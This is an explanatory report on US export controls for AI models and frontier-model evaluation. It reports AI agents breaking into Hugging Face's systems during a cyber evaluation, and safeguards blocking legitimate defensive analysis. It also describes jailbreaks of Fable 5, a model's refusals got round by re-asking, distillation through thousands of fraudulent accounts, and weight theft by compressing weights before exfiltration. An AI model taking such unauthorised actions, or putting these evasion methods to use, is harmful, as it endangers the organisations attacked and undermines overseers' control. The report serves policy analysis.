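# Export controls on advanced AI models and domestic evaluation standards for frontier systems

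## What does it mean to export an AI model?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how reach foreigners. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses most dual-use items. Congress gave BIS its present authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Until recently, BIS's use of these rules for AI was almost entirely limited to chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to two AI models already on sale, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from the US company Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as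 the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Around the same time, the government was building a process for testing the most capable models before release.

Export law developed around things that one party hands to another, such as a machine or a drawing. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that a model anyone can query over the internet at any hour does not look much like that. The rules for ordinary goods help show what could count as exporting a model.

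### How the licensing system works

An exporter first works out whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which means only that it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. "Item" covers commodities, software and technology, and BIS defines technology broadly as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing something, in forms that include blueprints, formulas and conversations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, jurisdiction extends to nearly everything inside the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers some foreign products that contain enough controlled US content (usually more than 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for the destinations under the tightest restrictions) or were made using specified US technology. Jurisdiction alone does not create a duty to get a licence. For example, an office chair in Ohio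 is subject to the EAR, but its owner can post it to Germany without a licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification*. Most US commercial exports do not need one.

Classification means finding the item on the Commerce Control List. BIS divides this list into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category into five product groups, lettered A to E. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, ECCN 2A226 covers certain valves with a bellows seal, where the 2 stands for materials processing and the A for equipment. In January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for AI model weights, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule that created this entry.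 Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, these items rarely need a licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a customer of concern, or are intended for a prohibited use.

If an item is listed, the exporter next looks up the destination. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and BIS publishes a Country Chart that matches those reasons to countries, so the same valve may need a licence for one country but not for another.

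Controls on end users and end uses can then override a favourable result. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes the Entity List, which names people and organisations that BIS believes act, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sending them even an EAR99 item can require a licence. End-use controls depend on what the recipient intends to do with the item. An exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence, whatever the item or destination. The Commerce Department cited another end-use control, on military intelligence, in June 2026. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a group of other heavily restricted countries. BIS reviews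 licence applications under this control with a presumption of denial.

BIS can announce a new licence requirement by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule binds everyone it describes. Several end-use controls, including the one on military intelligence, also let BIS write to a person individually to "inform" them that specific exports now need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion. This is called an is-informed letter, and it takes effect immediately. The government does not release such letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, though they often come before wider public restrictions.

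Two decisions about chips, both listed in a table compiled by the National Law Review, show the difference between a private letter and a published rule. In April 2025 BIS used a private letter to require licences for Nvidia's exports of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its securities filing is the only public record of the requirement. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed the terms for the more powerful H200 class of chips through a published rule that sets nine conditions. Neither decision went through the public comment period that ordinary rulemaking involves, but the rule gave outsiders a text they could read and applied the same terms to every seller.

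### Export, release and the foreign colleague

BIS (2016) revised the key definitions in a rule meant to bring them closer to the State Department's rules for weapons. The table applies the revised definitions to an imaginary Ohio company that makes valves covered by ECCN 2A226.

| Term | Meaning under the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | The company ships a valve to a customer in Germany |
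| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The German customer ships the valve on to Turkey |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The German customer sells the valve to a chemical plant across town |
| Release | Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person through inspection, or exchanging it with one in speech or writing | An engineer in Ohio talks the German customer through unpublished drawings on the phone |
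| Deemed export | A release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A visiting Indian researcher studies the same drawings at the Ohio plant |

The deemed export is the least intuitive of these because nothing crosses a border. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the Ohio company would check the rules for India. Universities deal with deemed exports constantly. *Deemed Exports*, a notice from East Tennessee State University, lists laboratory tours, phone calls and shared computer files among the ways they can happen.

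A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or one of certain people protected by immigration law, such as refugees. A green-card holder from India could therefore read the drawings freely. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are not organised under US law.

For software, the deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. Source code is the program as people write it, and object code is the translated version that a computer runs. Giving a foreign colleague in Ohio controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving them only the object code is not. Sending that object code to Germany would still be an export.

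### Four things a control on "a model" could reach

When a newspaper reports that a government has restricted "a model," readers cannot tell whether foreigners are barred from obtaining the weights or source code, using the running system, or receiving particular answers. Each restriction affects different people.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them and has enough computing power can run the model. Weights fit the existing export definitions well. If a developer copies its weights to a customer's data centre in Dublin, that is an export. If the customer forwards them to Singapore, that is a reexport, and if it passes them to another Dublin company, that is an in-country transfer. Controls on weights would affect foreign buyers who want their own copy. Ordinary users would notice nothing, as Rozenshtein observes, because a commercial model's weights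 never leave the developer's servers. One exclusion would matter to developers with servers abroad. BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software under end-to-end encryption as an export, provided that the encryption meets federal standards and nobody deliberately stores the material in certain restricted countries. The exclusion lists sending, taking and storing, but not running a model.

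A model's source code includes the programs that train it and the programs that run it. Controls on this code would affect foreign engineers at the developer. For example, if the code needed a licence for China, each new file read by an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a US work visa would be a deemed export. The company would have to apply for a licence or move the engineer to other work. A colleague with a green card could keep working on the code without a licence.

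The same engineer would lose access under a control on weights if the job involved handling them. Rozenshtein thinks such a control could keep out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the problems that worry the government, and could eventually make it hard for US companies to recruit abroad. These effects depend on treating weights as technology. Humans can't read a file of weights, much as they can't read object code, which falls outside the deemed-export rule. But BIS classified weights as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

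Nearly all customers buy remote access to a model. They send prompts over the internet and get back answers, but never see the weights, architecture or code. A control on remote access would affect foreign subscribers, whether a bank in Lyon or a French student in Boston. It could easily affect Americans too, because a provider that cannot tell its users' nationalities apart has to shut out everyone to be sure of shutting out foreigners, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Whether remote access is an export at all is disputed, since BIS has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

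A single output might also count as controlled technology. Suppose someone abroad asks a model how to machine the bellows seal of a 2A226 valve, and the model produces correct instructions that no one has ever published. Those instructions might be technology because they are information necessary for producing a listed item. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably stretches that far. This theory would restrict only answers that contain such information, so the same user could still ask for a recipe or a translation. It also avoids the argument over what counts as a release, since the user plainly receives the text, as Harvard Law Review acknowledges. However, someone would have to determine which controlled item each answer helps to make or use. A provider handling millions of conversations a day could hardly do that by hand, so it would depend on automatic filters. This also isn't really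 a control on models, because a human engineer would need the same licence to email the same instructions.

### Why published models fall outside

Much of the world's AI use involves models that US export licensing cannot restrict. Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, fall outside the EAR because of a much older exclusion for published material, which also covers a textbook on valve design. Under BIS's definition, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. The control list, the Country Chart and the Entity List do not apply to published material.

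The exclusion clearly covers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the weights in June 2026 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. Other developers let people download their weights but restrict how they can be used. The exclusion might not apply if a licence limits redistribution, so it is safer to say that it covers "most" open-weight models than "all".

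The exclusion covers only what is already public, so an American company's weights remain subject to the EAR until the company posts them. A private modification of a public model appears to fall outside it. If a firm in Texas downloads GLM-5.2, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, the new weights are an unpublished item inside the United States, regardless of the base model's Chinese origin. Some of BIS's rules also apply to the activities of US persons rather than to items, so an American who knowingly helped a foreign chemical weapons programme could need a licence even if every tool involved was free to download.

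The exclusion can also change. BIS has already made exceptions to it for certain encryption software and for computer files that a machine tool can directly use to make a firearm. It could presumably try to add a third for model weights, but there is no known way to recall a file once thousands of people have copied it.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly avoid export controls by arguing that a closed model counts as published because anyone with a credit card can subscribe. But subscribers receive only the model's answers, so it is hard to see how its weights have become public.

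### Frontier models and the two ways of testing them

Governments worry most about "frontier" models, which in ordinary use means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December, even if it has not changed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, therefore reports how many months a model is behind the frontier. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model about six months older, according to the National Law Review.

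Those results come from capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. In a cyber evaluation, testers might give the model software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and write a working attack. They prefer to test the model with its safeguards disabled because they want to know the most it could do for anyone.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections against misuse work. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers then look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They record how much skill and time the jailbreak took, and whether it works on many requests or only one. A model's result on this test doesn't show how capable it is.

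People who argue about whether a model is safe often have different tests in mind. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted company had broken through Fable 5's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Both sides accepted that a safeguard had failed, but they disagreed about how widely it had failed and how much dangerous capability the failure had exposed. More safeguard testing could settle the first question, but the second would require evaluating the capabilities of Fable 5 and its competitors.

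Which test matters more depends on whether the foreigner gets the model's weights or only a subscription. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without filters, so the capability result is nearly all that matters for an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one. A foreign subscriber has to go through the developer's servers, where the filters are. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the case for barring every foreign user from a model because of some dangerous outputs depends on whether those filters work.

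## Why would a government restrict foreign access to a model?

A government that bars foreigners from a model needs a reason to worry about foreigners in particular. Four national-security reasons are common. Foreign militaries and intelligence services could use the model for cyberattacks. Criminals or terrorists could use it for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Rival developers could copy it. A country that restricts foreign access to its best models might also keep its lead in AI for longer.

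Officials tend to combine these arguments. When the US Commerce Department announced controls on model weights in January 2025, it cited chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and human rights abuses in its press release, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. But the four arguments have different premises, and evidence for one may not support another. All four also depend on the premise that foreigners who lose access can't soon get something just as good elsewhere.

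### Cyberattacks by foreign states

The argument about foreign states holds only if a frontier model helps substantially in attacking well-defended computers, hostile governments want to attack them, and those governments would be less able to do so without the model.

The evidence that models can help with cyberattacks became much stronger in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, including flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days"). A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target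 given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the designation on several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-days. In another assessment, led by human experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the victim's computer after the browser opened a single file. These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, and the benchmark results come from Astra with special access for security work, not the version ordinary subscribers use.

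The easiest premise to support is that some foreign actors have hostile intent. For example, the American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) warns that QTFY, a China-linked hacking group, is targeting the military and critical infrastructure.

The premise that withholding the model would make a difference is much weaker. A large intelligence service already employs people who find zero-days, so a model mostly offers it speed and scale. That could still matter a great deal. But such a service is also unusually good at evading restrictions, and it needs only a front company or a stolen American identity to get a subscription. Restricting access would cut off legitimate foreign users, such as a bank in Lyon, well before it cut off the intelligence service.

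Foreign spies who gained access to a model would still have to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse. Barring all foreigners adds little protection if those filters work, and if they don't, a patient attacker with an American account has the same opportunity as one in Beijing.

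### Criminals and terrorists

A government may worry that a model could give criminals and terrorists the expertise most of them lack to carry out crimes such as robbing a bank or poisoning a city. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides some evidence for this. It found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. In 2025 models also began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

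Someone who gets good answers about biology from a model still has to obtain the materials and do the work to make a weapon. The evidence on criminal hacking is more direct. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This supports the claim that criminals will use capable models, but it is much weaker evidence that American export controls would stop them, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its weights.

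Restricting access by nationality is also a poor way to stop criminals, because a dangerous answer about chemistry or computer code is no safer when the user is a citizen. If the government barred every foreign person from a model, an American planning a ransomware attack would keep his subscription, while a security engineer at a French hospital would lose hers.

A defender of the control could reply that nationality roughly indicates whether American police can reach someone. They can arrest the man in Ohio, but they may be able to do nothing about a gang in a country that refuses to cooperate. This argument is reasonable for ransomware, where the threat of prison might deter people, but weaker for biological weapons, where an arrest after the attack comes too late. It also supports restricting particular countries better than restricting all foreigners, since most foreigners live in countries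 whose police cooperate with the United States.

OpenAI instead sorts users by how risky they look. It makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Such a rule can catch the man in Ohio, but only if he does something to attract attention.

Some of the danger doesn't come from users. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm either because a malicious person misuses it or because it takes unauthorised actions on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. A ban on foreign customers would not have prevented this break-in.

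### Copying a model by stealing its weights

Stealing the weights is the most complete way to copy a model. The thief gets every capability the developer paid for and can remove the safeguards. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that adversaries have a growing incentive to try this as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop. They consider an attacker who compresses the weights before smuggling them out of a data centre. Weights are enormous files, so compressing them shortens the transfer and leaves less time to detect the theft.

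Hackers have targeted proprietary models and source code, and weights are among the "high-value targets", according to a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group quoted by CNN (2026). A commentary from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US companies, but cites no case. No confirmed theft of a US frontier model's weights appears to be public. The closest case is the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

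Theft of model weights is a serious worry, but a licence requirement is poorly suited to preventing it because thieves would ignore the requirement. An export control could help indirectly if it made good security a condition of storing weights abroad, or if it stopped developers from placing them in poorly guarded foreign data centres. Neither measure requires cutting off foreign users who only send prompts.

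### Copying a model by distillation

There is far more evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The developer of a weaker "student" model sends large numbers of questions to a stronger "teacher", collects the replies and uses them as training examples. The student learns to imitate the teacher without access to its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

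Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and technical traces, some of which led to specific researchers.

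The prompts focused on what Claude did best, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would give a student model worked solutions to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other American developers have reported similar activity. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, as Mahmood told the same committee in April. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory in which they named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the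 Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' activity, as Defense One (2026) reports. According to MeriTalk, the advisory described the extraction of billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The accusers have a commercial interest, because the companies they name sell competing models. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, published in the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. Chinese officials defended the practice to their American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

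Distillation becomes a security problem if it copies a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which Anthropic thinks is likely. Just Security adds that the copied abilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It is less clear how much ability distillation can copy. Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for large amounts of computing power. A distilled model that writes good business software may still be mediocre at finding zero-days.

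The main difficulty for export controls is that Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and the distillers still gained access through proxy services that resell it. One of these services managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A legal ban on Chinese customers would have duplicated Anthropic's own ban. A ban on all foreigners would presumably force providers to check everyone's identity, which would make fake accounts harder to open, but providers could run those checks without excluding honest foreign customers. The government can also penalize the distillers themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies whose distillation crossed the line into theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the government could use this approach against particular Chinese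 companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

### Keeping the lead

A government might restrict foreign access to preserve its lead in AI, even if no foreigner ever misused a model. In the American case, the premises are that the United States is ahead, that being ahead makes it safer, and that withholding the best models keeps it ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks putting the American lead at six to nine months, so that "every month counts". The article presents this as a reason people give for not slowing down AI development, but it could also support withholding models.

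However, withholding subscriptions may not do much to protect the American lead. A foreign company can't build a frontier model just by subscribing to one, though it can distil the model or use it to write code and speed up its own research. Most foreign customers do neither, and their payments help American companies stay ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

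Industry groups raised this objection in January 2025, when Jason Oxman, the head of a technology trade association, warned that controls could discourage the use of US technology, and Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the new rules would weaken American competitiveness. Both represented companies that stood to lose sales, but foreign customers do have alternatives. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to the National Law Review. OpenRouter's users are probably not typical, but they show how readily some customers will switch.

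This argument is stronger for controls on chips than for controls on model access. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that China couldn't have kept up as well as it has without American chips. A Chinese developer that loses its subscription to an American model can switch to a domestic one much more easily than it can replace the chips.

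### How long would foreigners have to wait?

All four arguments weaken once foreigners can download an equally capable model, so the value of a control depends heavily on how long that takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

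A general score may hide the abilities that worry governments most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore looked only at hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from this result. The lag in biology might be longer or shorter, so the cyber figure is not a sound basis for estimating how long a control would delay a bioweapon.

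Four months may be too short an estimate. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on Epoch's cyber index at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

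If a lag of four to seven months also held for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. That assumption is very uncertain. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Chinese developers may also stop publishing their strongest work. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights, after Beijing proposed an export ban of its own.

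Once a downloadable substitute is available, it has fewer protections. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who make them, but nobody can do this for a model running on someone else's computer. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. A control that pushes foreign attackers towards open-weight models therefore also prevents the American provider from monitoring them.

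### What do defenders lose?

A model's ability to find software flaws is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a model like Mythos 5 can help banks, utilities and hospitals repair weaknesses that an attacker would exploit. Many of these organisations are outside the United States and often run the same software as American ones. When a German engineer finds and reports a flaw in a widely used program, its American users get the repair too.

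After an American developer's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, also an American company, in July, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Safeguards caused this problem, not an export control, but a foreign company under an export control would face the same choice.

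Supporters of controls can reply that defenders may need only a few months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can repair systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is probably the best argument for temporary restrictions, because criminals who get a capable model later can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed.

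Repairs only help if people install them, though, and publishing a repair can itself reveal the flaw. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates containing them. Hospitals are slower still. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open-weight release who points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

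Preparation time is also useless to anyone who can't use the model during it. A ban on all foreigners would keep the model from foreign hospitals and software makers for as long as it kept it from criminals, leaving them all exposed on the day it ended. A narrower control could avoid much of this. Anthropic at first shared Mythos with only 40 organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom that provide technology for critical infrastructure, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. OpenAI released Astra widely but limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to admit more defenders later. Most people don't need a model that can break into a hardened browser, so they lose little if that ability is withheld.

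Even a narrow control has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might occasionally slow or stop legitimate defensive work and some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

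## What did the 2025 rule on model weights control, and why was it withdrawn?

The United States has put AI models on its export control list only once, in ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. BIS issued the rule in the Biden administration's final days, never enforced it, and repealed it in November 2026.

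BIS reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish their designs and supporting code, and competitors can work out much of the rest, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. An adversary that could get neither the weights nor the chips would gain little from the code, so BIS restricted weights and chips in the same rule. It also worried that a single leak, to a terrorist group for example, would be permanent.

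BIS did not restrict remote access because it wanted foreigners to keep using even the best models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send prompts to a model. The entry therefore did nothing to stop distillation.

### A threshold in training operations

The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A cluster of chips performing 10^19 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that total. BIS counted later training, such as fine-tuning, towards the total, but not collecting and preparing data.

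BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Those models had shown some worrying abilities, and government experts expected the next generation to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

Training compute has a practical advantage as a trigger for control. Developers set a compute budget before they start, so they can know whether they will need a licence before anyone has tested the model. The disadvantage is that governments care about what a model can do, and compute measures this only roughly. BIS called it a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. (The review framework of 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities instead.)

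### Which models escaped control

The rule exempted published weights, whatever their size. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", because small companies and independent safety researchers depend on them.

Closed models weaker than the best published one were exempt too. BIS saw no reason for anyone to steal a model when a better one was free to download. Under this exemption, in Note 2 to the entry, the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, a closed model might have become exempt after about that long. A foreign developer could even have made closed American models exempt by publishing a better one.

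However, Note 2 compared training operations rather than test scores, exempting any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, as measured by a set of common benchmarks. Suppose matching that model took 2×10^26 operations. Read literally, the note would exempt a closed model trained efficiently with 1.5×10^26, even if it outperformed every published model. It would also require a licence for a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 3×10^26. BIS itself observed that closed developers had private techniques for getting more capability from the same compute, which makes the first case plausible. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. They could also rely on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI.

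A third exemption, in Note 1, covered closed models built on published ones. Without it, a company that downloaded a large open-weight model and privately trained it further on customer-service records might have needed a licence to send the result to its own office abroad. According to the preamble, the exemption allowed extra training of up to 2×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher.

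Suppose the best published model took 2×10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. A quarter of that is 5×10^25, which is more than 2×10^25, so a developer could add up to 5×10^25 operations before the entry applied. If the developer added 6×10^25, the total would be 2.6×10^26. The entry would control the resulting model because it would exceed the allowance for derived models, the general threshold and the number in Note 2.

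Readers may see the allowance quoted as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, which would have let the developer in this example add only 2×10^25 operations. The preamble gives the larger figures.

The developer could add more training if someone had since published a better model. If matching the new model took 4×10^26 operations, Note 2 would exempt the derived model until its total training reached that number, so the developer could add almost 2×10^26 operations.

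### Who could receive controlled weights?

ECCN 4E091 required a licence for exports to every country, unlike most entries on the control list. BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

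What mattered was the location of the headquarters of the recipient, or of its ultimate parent company, more than where the computers were.

| Recipient of the weights | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| A US developer's own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| A French company's data centre in Paris or Nairobi | No licence, on the same conditions |
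| An Indian company's data centre in Bangalore | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| The same Indian company's subsidiary in Paris | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

No company could use the exception to put weights in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The security conditions appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text. Recipients had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet the people with unescorted access to the building, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. These conditions addressed theft much more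 directly than a licence requirement alone would have, but recipients had until January 2026 to meet them.

The rule also did not require a licence for most foreign researchers at American developers. It exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the exempt countries, including the United States.

### Weights trained abroad

BIS used a "foreign direct product rule" to stop developers from avoiding the rule by training their models outside the United States. A foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with specified American technology. BIS believed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

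If a French company trained a closed model with 3×10^26 operations in Paris, using Nvidia chips, the weights would be subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on them. The company could share them with a German firm under the exception, but it would need a US licence to give them to an Indian firm, and BIS would probably refuse. The same restrictions would apply if the company later fine-tuned the model on chips that the rule did not cover.

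BIS also warned cloud companies about customers who rent chips to train their own models. If a company headquartered outside the exempt countries trained a controlled model on rented American computers, it would probably want to send the weights to its home country, which would be an export. BIS told providers to ask about this in advance, because a provider that helped with an unlicensed export could itself be liable. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* argues that this effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese AI developers. BIS's earlier chip rules had not clearly done so.

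### Objections to the rule

American allies and technology companies said the rule could weaken US competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent firms thought the rule would hinder American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it.

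The Trump administration agreed with the critics. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS also objected that the rule had strained relations with countries given "second-tier" status. The list of exempt countries left out Israel, Iceland and much of Eastern Europe, although they are friendly to the United States.

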